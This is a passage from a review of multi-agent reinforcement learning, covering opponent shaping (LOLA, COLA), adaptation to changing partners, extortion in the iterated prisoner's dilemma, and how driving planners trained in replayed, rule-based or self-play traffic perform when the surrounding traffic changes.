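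When all three probabilities start at 0.5, the ordinary gradient is −0.5 for both $c$ and $d$, so a naive learner defects more often whatever its opponent did. With $\eta = 0.25$, the extra term adds 1 to the gradient for $c$ and subtracts 1 from the gradient for $d$, making the totals +0.5 and −1.5. Agent 1 therefore learns to reward cooperation and punish defection, which is tit-for-tat. The opponent's own gradient is $2(c-d) - 1$, so once $c$ exceeds $d$ by more than 0.5, a naive opponent starts learning to cooperate. If $\eta$ is below 1/8, however, the extra term is initially too small to offset the ordinary gradient, and $c$ falls along with $d$.

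Over 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0%, compared with 20.8% for pairs of naive learners, and lost 1.06 a round instead of 1.98. Foerster and colleagues also paired agents that used different learning rules, and the table gives the average payoff per round to the agent named on the left. Second-order LOLA assumes that its opponent is a LOLA agent.

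| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

An agent that switches from naive learning to LOLA does better whether its opponent is naive or uses LOLA. A naive opponent also benefits from the switch, losing 1.54 per round instead of 1.99. Second-order LOLA, which assumes that the opponent uses LOLA, does worse than LOLA against a naive opponent and even against one that does use LOLA.

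*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) points out that these results come from tabular policies, which store one probability per situation. Foerster and colleagues also tried neural networks in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins of either colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. That figure fell to about 60% when the agents had to estimate each other's parameters from observed play, so most of the improvement over chance depended on direct access to the opponent's network.

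LOLA also requires knowledge of how the opponent learns. When two LOLA agents play each other, each models the other as a naive opponent that it can shape without being shaped in return. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) call this behaviour "arrogant" in *COLA*. Earlier researchers had suspected that this mismatch is why LOLA can move agents away from stable fixed points, the equivalent in games of local minima in ordinary training.

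Adding more levels of reasoning does not reliably remove the mismatch. In one simple game with an assumed learning rate of 0.1, Willi and colleagues found that their measure of inconsistency fell from 0.08 for LOLA to 0.000002 for the sixth-order version. With a rate of 1, it rose from 128 to 131,072. They therefore trained networks to produce updates in which each agent correctly predicts the other's step. They proved that even these consistent updates can fail to preserve stable fixed points, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation. The new method did not find tit-for-tat, though its total payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were close to the best possible.

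Foerster and colleagues compare their training setup to a fleet of automated cars whose developer collects data and periodically sends out a new policy. LOLA would be hard to apply to such a fleet because it differentiates through the other agents' learning rule, and the learning rule of the people around the cars is unknown.

### Adapting to an opponent that improves between rounds

An agent can also learn to adapt quickly without a model of how its opponent learns. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) tested this with simulated sumo bouts between multi-legged robots. A robot wins by pushing its opponent out of the ring or making the opponent's body touch the ground.

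Their method is a form of meta-learning, which trains a procedure for updating a policy as well as the policy itself. In a one-step version, the agent starts from stored parameters $\theta$ and adjusts them using its recent bouts against version $i$ of the opponent:

$$\phi = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta} L_i(\theta).$$

Here the loss $L_i$ is the negative of the reward against version $i$. Training chooses $\theta$ and the step size $\alpha$ so that the adjusted policy $\phi$ does well against version $i+1$. Ordinary fine-tuning would prepare the agent for version $i$, which it will not meet again.

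For the main test, Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained three new opponents by self-play and saved a snapshot after each iteration. The agents being tested then faced a later snapshot each round. They had 3 episodes per round to adapt, while the opponents had trained for 90 episodes between snapshots. In most cases the meta-learning agents raised their win rates within about 100 episodes. Agents that did not adapt, adapted only through their network's memory, or continued ordinary training often did worse in later rounds.

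The meta-learning agents had an advantage only when data was scarce. With more than 50 episodes per round, agents that continued ordinary training could compete with the improving opponents. Extra data barely helped the meta-learning agents because they always took three steps from the same starting point.

The opponents in this test are snapshots from training that finished before the test began. They get stronger each round but, like agents in a log replay, do not respond to what the ego agent does. Every adaptation method therefore faces the same opponents, but no opponent learns to target the ego agent's weaknesses.

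In another experiment, Al-Shedivat and colleagues let both sides adapt. They randomly paired agents from a population of 105 for 1,000 matches of 100 rounds each. Among agents with the same body and type of network, the meta-learners earned the highest skill ratings. They then made ten copies of each agent and removed losers and duplicated winners over ten generations, after which meta-learners dominated the population. This experiment is better evidence about mutual adaptation, although all the agents came from the same training programme.

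### Influencing a partner's next strategy

An agent that adapts quickly is still only keeping up with its opponent's changes. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) trained agents to influence those changes. Their example is an automated car that has to slow the traffic behind it before road works. A driver who meets this car for the first time may brake when it brakes, but if she saw no reason for it to brake, she may drive around it the next time.

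In their model, the co-agent follows a hidden strategy $z^i$ throughout interaction $i$ and may then change it:

$$z^{i+1} \sim f(\,\cdot \mid z^i, \tau^i),$$

where $\tau^i$ is the ego agent's record of the interaction. The ego agent never observes $z$. A network called an encoder turns the last interaction into a prediction of the next strategy, and a second network, the decoder, uses this prediction to reconstruct what happens in the next interaction. Errors in the reconstruction train both networks. The policy receives the predicted strategy as an input, and training maximises reward over the whole series of interactions.

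A robot learns to influence its partner only if training gives enough weight to later encounters. In the policy-regret example, the partner at the doorway yields only after one collision. With a discount factor of 0.9 per encounter, always going scores 17 in total and always waiting scores 10. With a factor of 0.8, always going scores only 2 and always waiting scores 5.

Xie and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments and with two robot arms playing air hockey. The opposing arm aimed away from wherever the ego arm had last blocked. The ego arm learned to choose its blocks so that the next shot came where it could block best, although it received no separate reward for influencing the other arm. The method outperformed the alternatives they tried.

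The opposing arm changed its aim between interactions, but its rule $f$ for doing so stayed the same. It was therefore a reactive co-agent with a memory of the last interaction, and the ego agent could learn the rule once and keep using it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that other agents may not have such predictable strategies if they use reinforcement learning themselves, but consider it reasonable to assume that people do in many settings. But a person who noticed that the ego agent was drawing her shots to one side might well change her rule.

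### Cooperation from a mixed pool of co-players

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, let co-agents change both within and between episodes. They aimed for cooperation without LOLA's assumptions about the opponent's learning rule, and without the common alternative of dividing agents into naive learners that update often and meta-learners that update slowly.

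The game is a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector earns 2 and its partner loses 1. Each learning agent is a small recurrent network that reads the whole history of the episode. It plays half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a tabular agent, whose five cooperation probabilities are drawn at random and never change. It gets no label for the type of opponent.

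Weis and colleagues tried two training algorithms. One, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is a standard method that treats the other agents as part of the environment. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains the network to predict the next observation, action and reward, then uses it as a simulator. For each possible action $a$ after history $x$, the agent simulates 15 rounds ahead to estimate the return $\hat Q(x,a)$, and adjusts its predicted action probabilities $p(a \mid x)$ accordingly:

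$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto p(a \mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\,\hat Q(x,a)\big).$$

The constant $\beta$ controls the size of the adjustment. After each of 30 phases, the researchers retrain the network on all the games so far to stabilise it, because its predictions affect its own training data.

The learning agents came to cooperate with each other with either algorithm. Removing the tabular agents led to mutual defection, as did telling each agent which opponent it faced. The results are averages over ten random seeds. For PPI, the version without tabular agents also used different pretraining data, which may have contributed to the defection, but the A2C agents defected too, and A2C has no such pretraining.

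To explain the result, Weis and colleagues built up the process in stages. They first trained an agent only against tabular agents. These vary so much that no single strategy suits them all, so the agent learned to infer its opponent's strategy from the first rounds and switch to the best response. This is in-context learning, because the agent adapts to what has happened in the current episode while its weights stay fixed.

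They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation the partner's best reply while keeping most of the benefit for itself. For example, an extorting agent might cooperate 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and always defect after its partner defects. Each time the partner cooperates, it gives up 1 and gets back 1.2 on average in the next round, so it gains by cooperating. If the partner always cooperates, it earns 0.2 a round and the extorting agent earns 1.4.

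In the experiment, the PPI extorter earned about 0.9. The A2C extorter earned about 1.25, which is more than the 1 an agent gets from mutual cooperation. In this game, an agent whose opponent averages 1.25 can earn at most 0.5. Because the A2C games ran irregularly, Weis and colleagues suspected that the extorter had found a complicated adversarial strategy.

Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other. In the 60% example, each agent now has a partner that returns 1.2 for the 1 it gives up by cooperating, so both gain by cooperating more. In the experiment, each agent likewise drew more cooperation from the other within an episode, and the weight updates then reinforced it. The PPI agents ended up cooperating. The A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first, but with some seeds they later collapsed into defection.

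The mixed pool maintains all these pressures at once. Tabular opponents reward an agent for continuing to adapt within the episode, and adapting lets the other learner extort it. An agent that knows its opponent's identity doesn't need to infer anything, so cooperation can't develop this way.

Training with a learning partner was therefore not enough to produce cooperation, or robust play in laser tag. Half the pool was co-agents that never learn, and the result depended on their variety. Yet the new learner extorted the agent trained only with such co-agents. That agent adapted well to any co-agent with fixed habits, but it could not tell those habits from ones that an opponent had learned in order to exploit it.

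### Inferring a partner's strategy during play

Recent work on cooperative games aims at a more modest kind of adaptation, in which the ego agent identifies its partner's strategy during an episode and chooses a suitable response. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents one such method, TALENTS. It trains a network on recordings of many agents to compress each agent's behaviour into a short list of numbers, then groups these lists into clusters. The ego agent trains with simulated partners from every cluster and learns a response to each.

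During play, each cluster predicts the partner's next action, and a weight $w_k$ records how well cluster $k$ has been doing. Clusters that predict badly lose weight. After each step, an algorithm called fixed share redistributes a small fraction $\alpha$ of the total equally among the $K$ clusters:

$$w_k \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_k + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $\tilde w_k$ is the weight after the latest prediction. Suppose there are two clusters, and the right one gives the partner's actual move twice the probability that the wrong one does. If the partner changes strategy after 100 steps, weights without sharing take another 100 steps to become even again. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the new strategy takes the lead after about seven.

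The researchers tested TALENTS in a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders. Its partners were 12 fixed agents that it had not trained with, each with its own preferences. In three of the four kitchens it had the highest average score, whichever of three populations supplied the training data. Its lead was sometimes small, as in the ring-shaped kitchen, where with one population it scored 648 and a single policy trained on the whole population scored 640. In the fourth kitchen, where the two cooks depend on each other for separate tasks, the single policy did better with all three populations, by 79 to 57 in its best case. The researchers suspect that TALENTS spent too much of its training there with unskilled partners, with whom it rarely earned any reward.

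Another test replaced the partner with a different fixed agent halfway through the episode. A version of TALENTS without weight sharing did not detect the change and earned less in the second half. However, the replacement happened at a set time, regardless of the ego agent's behaviour.

They also ran a trial in which 119 people each played one four-minute round with each of three agents. TALENTS scored significantly higher than the other two. People can learn during four minutes, so this is the only one of these tests where the partner may have adapted in ways the researchers did not design. The analysis compares total scores and ratings, so it does not separate the effect of people's learning from the effect of their unfamiliar habits.

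Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, train a separate specialist for each group of partners. They group partners by cross-play, counting two agents as similar if they score nearly as well together as each does with its own training partner. They use "theory of mind" to mean predicting another agent's intentions, such as fetching an onion. They train one network to predict intentions across all groups and a separate network for each group. During play, the agent uses the specialist for the group whose network's predictions have been closest to the general network's.

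They argue that a single policy trained on a large pool tends to learn a compromise that works tolerably with every partner. They illustrate this with a signalling game in which each pair of agents has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4. As the pool of codes grew, a single policy fell behind their method. In Overcooked, the specialists matched or beat the single policy in six of seven kitchens when the agents could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. The specialists also gained more from larger pools of partners, in a test with pools of 5 to 75.

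The study used only fixed agents as test partners and had no human participants. The method can discover a partner's code or division of labour, which is very important when working with strangers. But if a partner learned to leave all the onions to the ego agent because the ego agent always fetched them, the method could switch to the right specialist without representing that the ego agent's own behaviour had contributed to the change.

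### Missing tests

The most informative experiment would train one agent with fixed co-agents and another with learning ones, give both the same amount of practice, and then test both against new co-agents that keep learning. None of these experiments does this. Weis and colleagues come closest, since they froze an agent trained only with fixed strategies and showed that a learner could extort it, but they did not run this test on the agents that had learned to cooperate in the mixed pool. The defeats of the defended Go programs are a reason not to assume that those agents would resist extortion.

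The games are also small. A policy with five probabilities, or a recurrent network choosing between two actions, has far fewer habits for a partner to discover than a car in traffic does. People took part only in the TALENTS trial, and they met each agent once. An experiment on how people learn to use an agent's habits would have to bring the same people back after they had time to notice those habits.

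## Driving simulators: replayed, rule-following and self-play traffic

Researchers can fill the same recorded street scene with different kinds of simulated traffic. A planner, the software that decides where a car goes, can train among cars that repeat their recorded movements (log replay), cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), or copies of itself, and then be tested in another kind of traffic. As in cross-play, the other drivers do not learn during these tests.

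Some traffic is also harder for every planner. A replayed car doesn't brake in response to the planner's car, so even a careful planner collides more often in replay. To separate difficulty from overfitting, researchers have to test the same change in traffic on planners trained in some other way.

### Waymax: learning to rely on cars that brake

Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) report an early cross-test in *Waymax*, which describes a simulator built on nine-second recordings of city traffic. They used a neural-network version of Q-learning to train some planners in log replay and others in IDM traffic, where cars kept to their recorded paths but adjusted their speed to avoid a crash. The reward was −1 for a collision and −1 for leaving the road, with nothing for progress or comfort. The table gives the share of test scenes with a collision, averaged over three training runs.

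| Training traffic | Tested in IDM traffic | Tested in log replay |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 6.50% | 25.15% |
| Log replay | 4.91% | 8.67% |

(Fu and colleagues leave the labels for the 8.67% result blank, but it is the only combination left.)

The planners trained in IDM traffic collided 3.9 times as often in replay as in IDM traffic, which Fu and colleagues report as "over 4x". They believe these planners had learned to exploit IDM cars. IDM cars stop to avoid collisions, so the planner has little reason to learn to avoid collisions itself.

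For example, suppose the ego car, travelling at 15 m/s, pulls in 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s. With the parameters that Treiber and colleagues used, an IDM car brakes at 6.7 m/s², an emergency stop, and the ego car receives no penalty. A replayed car keeps closing at 5 m/s and hits the ego car five seconds later.

Replay was also the harder test for planners trained in it, with a collision rate 1.8 times as high as in IDM traffic. If that factor measures difficulty, planners trained in IDM traffic still had about 2.2 times as many collisions in replay as difficulty alone would predict. They also collided more often in IDM traffic than the replay-trained planners did, so training in replay led to fewer collisions in both tests.

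These planners were crude, however. With no reward for driving sensibly, they covered 1.6 to 2.2 times the distance that the recorded drivers did. Waymax also counts every overlap between two vehicles as a collision, even when a replayed car hits the ego car from behind. Fu and colleagues chose simple designs to demonstrate the simulator and expected others could improve on them considerably. The experiment is good evidence that planners can exploit traffic that gives way to them, but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a well-designed planner.

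### Mixing reactive and replayed traffic

A planner can exploit replay too. Yadav and Meisen (2026) point out in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* that a gap in replayed traffic opens at the recorded moment whatever the ego car does. The planner can learn to wait for the gap and never has to negotiate for one.

Their own model predicts the ego car's path for the next six seconds, follows the first part of it, and then predicts again. In training, they let the model drive for two seconds at a time and taught it to return to the recorded path from wherever it had ended up. They trained one version among replayed cars and another among cars controlled by a second network. This network takes the ego car's position into account and receives a point on each car's recorded route, so the simulated cars react but still head where the real ones went. In a third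 version, half the surrounding cars reacted and half followed their recorded paths.

All three versions were tested the same way on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, with every other car replayed from the recording. The table shows the percentage of six-second drives with a collision, by how often the model made a new prediction.

| Training traffic | Every 6 s | 3 s | 2 s | 1.5 s | 1 s | 0.5 s |
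|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 2.96 | 2.59 | 2.38 | 2.31 | 2.24 | 3.08 |
| Reactive | 2.89 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 3.35 |
| Half and half | 2.90 | 2.49 | 2.18 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 3.10 |

The mixture did best at the four middle settings and came within 0.02 points of the best at the other two. The differences are small. At one-second intervals the mixture beat replay by 0.24 points, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.16.

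The timing of the collisions differed more. In the first second, reactive training gave over 23% fewer collisions than replay training. Between four and six seconds, replay training did better, especially with a new prediction every half second. Yadav and Meisen suggest that their simulated cars may drift or become passive over several seconds, while replayed cars keep driving as assertively as the people in the recordings.

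The first-second result is weak evidence that reactive training teaches negotiation, though they take it as confirmation. The replayed cars could never respond to the model, and at every setting except the half-second one, the model did not revise its prediction during the first second. The test therefore measured the quality of a single opening prediction.

In another experiment, they kept all the traffic in replay but also trained the model to predict the other cars' movements. Collisions fell by 3.4%, 5.2% and 3.1% at the two-second, 1.5-second and one-second settings. The fully reactive version, which was also trained on this prediction task, had 5.9%, 7.8% and 6.3% fewer collisions than replay alone at those settings. About half to two-thirds of its advantage may therefore have come from the prediction task rather than from the reactions.

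Training the model on the consequences of its own mistakes reduced collisions more than changing how the other cars were controlled. At one-second intervals, a version trained only on recordings, with no simulated driving, collided in 2.74% of drives. Adding simulated driving among replayed cars cut this to 2.24%, and mixing in reactive cars cut it to 2.00%.

Reactive traffic can also help produce training examples. In *SIMSCALE*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for planners that use camera images. They took 100,000 recorded scenes, moved the ego car up to 20 m along the road and 2 m sideways from its recorded course, and rendered the camera views from there. The IDM controlled the other cars, so they could brake for the ego car in its new position. The correct response came from a matching piece of human driving or from a rule-based planner.

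Training on both these simulated scenes and the real ones raised scores by up to 8.6 points on a benchmark of difficult scenes and up to 2.9 points on a broader one. Scores kept rising as the team added simulated scenes, even with the same amount of real data. Tian and colleagues also report that reactive traffic made the simulated data more effective. Planners that copy demonstrations have less opportunity to exploit the IDM than the Waymax planners, which learned by trial and error to avoid penalties.

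### The case for replay: DriveMLP

Replay has a further advantage for developers who want to use the recorded human driver as a teacher. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, trained a small planner by reinforcement learning in replay and rewarded it for staying close to the recorded driver. If $\delta_t$ is the distance between the ego car and the recorded driver's position at step $t$, and $\kappa_t$ is the distance the recorded driver covered in that step, the reward for position is

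$$r_t^{\text{pos}} = \exp\Big(-\frac{\delta_t}{3\,\kappa_t}\Big),$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. A car in exactly the right place earns 1. A car that is off by three steps' worth of driving earns 0.37. A similar term rewards matching the recorded speed, and the total gives position a weight of 0.7 and speed 0.3.

This reward makes sense only if the recorded path is still a good one. Suppose the recorded driver slowed down to let another car merge. In replay, that car always merges at the same moment, so slowing down remains correct. In reactive traffic, if the ego car arrives a little late, the other car may have already gone or stopped to wait. The reward would still favor slowing down, even though there is no longer a car merging ahead. Canevaro and colleagues conclude that their reward is not well defined once other drivers react.

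Replay has the opposite problem, since the other cars become unrealistic as soon as the ego car departs from the recording. The team therefore ended an episode when the ego car hit something, left the road or drove at a speed too different from the recorded driver's. Without the speed rule, the planner's score in replay fell from 90.4 to 86.9.

DriveMLP was tested on nuPlan twice, once with the other vehicles replaying their recorded movements and once with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controlling them. The table compares it with four planners that learned by imitating recordings, without simulated driving, and with DriveMLP's own network trained the same way as those four. The test set, Val14, contains 1,118 scenes, and the maximum score is 100.

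| Planner | Replay | IDM traffic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 77.0 | −7.3 |
| PLUTO | 88.9 | 78.1 | −10.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 82.8 | −7.1 |
| Flow Planner | 90.4 | 83.3 | −7.1 |
| DriveMLP | 90.4 | 86.5 | −3.9 |
| Same network, imitation only | 53.6 | 32.4 | −21.3 |

IDM traffic was easier than replay in Waymax, but every planner in this table did worse in IDM traffic than in replay. Canevaro and colleagues suspect that imitation from recordings teaches a planner to rely on accidental correlations between the behavior of other cars and the human driver's actions, which hold in replay but break when the other cars react. DriveMLP also trained in replay, but its own actions affected the situations it faced next, and its performance dropped the least.

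So a planner trained without reacting cars can cope with IDM traffic. But the team had no version trained in reactive traffic to compare it with, and the test may be too easy to reveal a weakness in negotiation. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports that PDM, a rule-based planner that cannot change lanes, scores 92.1 on the same scenes in IDM traffic. PDM tries out 15 versions of the IDM with different target speeds and picks the best.

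DriveMLP's known faults include failing to take gaps it could have used, as one would expect from a planner trained in traffic that never made room for it. Its training also gives little weight to later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.7 and one decision per second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 3% of its value, so the planner has almost no incentive to account for how its driving might influence others later in the same encounter.

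### Gigaflow: self-play with random rewards

In self-play, one network drives every car, so the other cars need no recordings or rules. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) describes the largest published example, Gigaflow. Its network drove 1.6 billion km in simulation over ten days of training.

If every car had the same fixed reward, they would all drive in much the same way. Gigaflow therefore draws separate random reward weights for each car in each episode and passes them to the network as an input. The network learns a range of driving styles, and each car trains among others that may drive more recklessly or more timidly than it does.

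Distelzweig and colleagues built their own version of this method and published the details. A driver receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and a penalty of $\alpha + 0.1v$ for a collision at speed $v$ (in m/s), where $\alpha$ is drawn from between 0 and 3. At 10 m/s, the penalty is 1.2 for a reckless driver with $\alpha = 0.2$ and 4 for a careful driver with $\alpha = 3$. Suppose each must either force its way into a gap or never reach its goal. If the chance of a collision is $p$, forcing its way in has a positive expected reward when $1 - p$ exceeds $p$ times the penalty. The reckless driver will therefore accept a collision risk of up to 45%, and the careful driver up to 20%.

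Gigaflow beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks, including tests in recorded real-world scenes, without training on any human driving data. Those results are the strongest evidence that a planner trained in self-play can drive in other kinds of traffic.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured an average of 3 million km between incidents in self-play traffic, where the other cars ran on the same network. Like the near-perfect scores of Hanabi agents playing with the partners they trained with, this figure does not estimate performance with people, so it doesn't show how far the car would drive between incidents in human traffic.

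Random weights also vary drivers' goals more than the way they coordinate. A reckless driver and a careful one controlled by the same network may still share an unspoken rule about who goes first at a junction. Other-play addressed this problem in Hanabi by relabelling the colours, but roads have few such symmetries.

### BehaviorBench: the same planner in eight kinds of traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues used the BehaviorBench benchmark to test self-play planners in other traffic. It runs on PufferDrive, an open simulator fast enough for training on a scale that would be impractical in nuPlan. Their main self-play planner trained for $10^{11}$ steps of 0.1 seconds, or about 317 years of driving, in roughly 20 hours on eight GPUs. Its reward was fixed, without Gigaflow's random weights, and covered only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal.

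The researchers chose 1,000 recorded scenes with a lot of interaction, such as merges, blocked lanes and turns across traffic. A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise its score depends on comfort and on how well it keeps to its lane.

The table gives the average score out of 100 and, in brackets, the percentage of scenes in which the planner caused a collision. SMART is a network trained to imitate the human drivers in Waymo's recordings. The IDM and SMART can each be used as the planner or as the surrounding traffic.

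| Planner | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | Log replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 59.5 (0.5) | 46.7 (4.0) | 38.8 (21.2) |
| PDM | 29.1 (0.9) | 24.0 (1.7) | 20.6 (3.1) |
| IDM | 20.5 (1.5) | 15.1 (1.7) | 12.1 (3.6) |
| SMART | 33.3 (3.5) | 27.7 (14.3) | 37.7 (8.7) |

The self-play planner did best in self-play traffic, and its collision rate was eight times as high among IDM cars. Distelzweig and colleagues describe the difference as an order of magnitude when they compare versions saved during training. The planner caused a collision in more than a fifth of the scenes with replayed traffic. Among SMART cars, the most human-like reactive traffic, it scored 48.5 and caused a collision in 4.6% of scenes.

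Longer training did not steadily reduce the planner's collision rate in IDM traffic. In tests of versions saved throughout training, the rate there remained far higher than in self-play traffic, where it stayed near zero. The gap was even larger for a planner trained with a more detailed reward, which also covered comfort and lane-keeping.

### How much of the drop is overfitting

Judged by score alone, the self-play planner declined about as much as two other planners when the traffic changed. Its score fell from 59.5 in self-play traffic to 46.7 among IDM cars (a 22% loss) and 38.8 in replay (35%). PDM, which has no training to overfit, lost 17% and 29%, and the simple IDM planner lost 27% and 41%. Most of the self-play planner's decline therefore seems to reflect harder traffic.

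Collision rates are better evidence of overfitting. From self-play traffic to IDM traffic, the rate rose by a factor of 8 for the self-play planner, 1.9 for PDM, 1.1 for the IDM planner and 4.1 for SMART. The last three factors are estimates of how much difficulty alone raises collisions, and the self-play planner's factor was between two and seven times as large. None of these estimates is ideal. PDM, for example, reached its goal in fewer than a third of these scenes, so it often stayed out of the conflicts in which a more assertive planner might crash.

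Much of the effect also disappears in ordinary driving. On a second set of 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, the self-play planner caused collisions in 3 scenes with self-play traffic and 14 with IDM traffic, while PDM caused them in 2 and 12. The ratios are uncertain with counts this small, but there is no sign that the change in traffic affected the self-play planner more than PDM. What the self-play planner learned about its own kind of traffic seems to matter mainly where drivers have to negotiate.

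The replay result is also weaker because BehaviorBench does not yet include traffic lights or stop signs. The recorded drivers obeyed both, so the replayed cars move as if the signals were there, but the planner cannot see them. A planner that enters a junction could meet a stream of replayed cars that had a green light, and some of the collisions in the 21.2% may have happened this way. Replayed cars hitting the ego car from behind do not simply account for the figure, because the benchmark does not normally blame the ego car for those collisions.

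The researchers also trained a second network with random reward weights and used it to create aggressive, normal and cautious traffic. The self-play planner did almost as well among aggressive drivers (58.4) as among copies of itself. It scored lowest among cautious drivers (44.3), where its collision rate was 5.9%, compared with 0.9% among aggressive ones. PDM's collision rate differed little between the two (0.6% and 1.0%). A planner trained only with decisive drivers may misjudge hesitant ones, and testing only in aggressive traffic would not reveal this.

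Distelzweig and colleagues call Gigaflow's random weights a highly effective but resource-intensive answer to overfitting. Their comparison does not include a planner trained that way, so it does not show how much the weights would narrow the gap. The difference between 5 and 40 collisions in 1,000 scenes is too large to be chance, but they did not repeat the training runs, and another run might produce a planner with a larger or smaller gap.

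A less demanding remedy, combining the self-play planner with PDM, worked well in IDM traffic. PDM drives until all 15 of its options look bad, and the self-play network then proposes eight actions. The software simulates each action for one second, assuming the other cars hold their speed and direction, and takes the best. Among IDM cars, the combination scored 48.5 and had a collision rate of 0.5%, compared with 4.0% for the self-play planner alone. In replayed traffic, it still caused a collision in 14.6% of scenes.

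Results on older benchmarks fit the same pattern. On nuPlan's Val14 scenes, a self-play planner scored 67.2, compared with 86.5 for DriveMLP. On interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenes, it scored 42.1, while Canevaro and colleagues report 37.1 for DriveMLP. The two teams report similar interPlan scores for Diffusion Planner (25.8 and 24.7), so the comparison is probably fair. Self-play seems to make a planner more assertive, which helps in difficult interactions, but also makes its driving rougher elsewhere.

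### Habits that self-play drivers share

A self-play planner can fail even among its own copies. In August 2026 a replication study from Tartu reported pairs of cars that brake for each other and never resolve the standoff, like the two robots in the doorway game when both wait. Two copies of a network that acts without randomness will do the same thing if they see mirror images of the same scene, so if one waits, both do. Random reward weights make exact symmetry rare, but two cautious drivers can still stop for each other. Robotaxis have had similar standoffs on real streets.

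The Tartu study also found that the cars had learned to yield in a way that ignores stop lines. This can work well among copies, since every car follows the same habit. But a human driver on the main road expects the car at the stop line to wait, and may not notice that it is following a different rule until both are in the junction. The habit is similar to the private colour codes in Hanabi, except that here people already have a convention and the simulator gave the cars no reason to learn it.

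DriveZero also examined self-play for driving and found no consistent advantage. That fits BehaviorBench, where the self-play planner beat PDM in the interactive scenes with every kind of traffic but lost to it in the random scenes.

### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Self-play traffic does not closely resemble human driving. Distelzweig and colleagues rated each kind of traffic with a standard measure of realism, on which real recordings score 0.80 and random movement scores 0.41. SMART scored 0.74, the IDM 0.67 and plain self-play 0.64. Self-play traffic with random reward weights scored between 0.65 and 0.68, so the extra variety made it only a little more realistic.

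Several researchers have therefore tried to keep self-play close to human driving. A common approach is to train a model $\pi_H$ on recordings of people and penalise the self-play policy $\pi$ for departing from it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \Big(R_t - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_H(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the policy chooses actions with the same probabilities as the human model, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The constant $\beta$ scales the penalty.

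Suppose a merge works equally well whether the main road or the ramp goes first, and the human model gives these conventions a 90% and a 10% chance. A policy that always lets the main road go first has a divergence of 0.11 from the human model, and one that always lets the ramp go first has a divergence of 2.30. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.23. Plain self-play would pick either convention by chance. The penalty is large enough to select the human one, but small enough that the policy can still depart from human habits to prevent a collision.

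SPACeR anchors self-play to human driving by rewarding the policy for actions that people would be likely to take, as predicted by a much larger network trained on recorded traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues, whose earlier work includes PufferDrive, also anchored self-play to human driving in a June 2026 paper.

SMART's results show why developers also keep the ordinary reward. SMART drove the most realistically in BehaviorBench, but as a planner it caused a collision in 14.3% of the interactive scenes with IDM traffic, the highest rate of the four planners. Imitation teaches a planner human conventions but gives it little practice at recovering from situations that the recorded drivers avoided.

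A planner can learn from the human model that traffic on the main road goes first, but not how drivers would treat a car once they had learned that the car always gives way. The model, like any frozen partner, does not adapt to the planner's behavior.

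## Robots among people: simulated crowds and trials with human partners

Unlike a road, a busy hallway has no lanes, signals or rules about who goes first. A delivery robot often gets through one only because people shift a little to make room. Its software can go wrong by failing to account for this or by relying on it.

### The freezing robot problem

Many planners for crowds predict each pedestrian's path, then search for a route that stays clear of all the predictions. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how this leads to the freezing robot problem. In a complex enough crowd, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves. A frozen robot may also oscillate indefinitely, and it can still end up in a collision (*Frozone*, 2020).

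Uncertainty seems to be the obvious cause. If the possible sideways error in a forecast grows by 0.4 m on each side for every second ahead, then the forecast for a single walker five seconds ahead covers a band 4 m wide, enough to fill most corridors. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this the uncertainty explosion.

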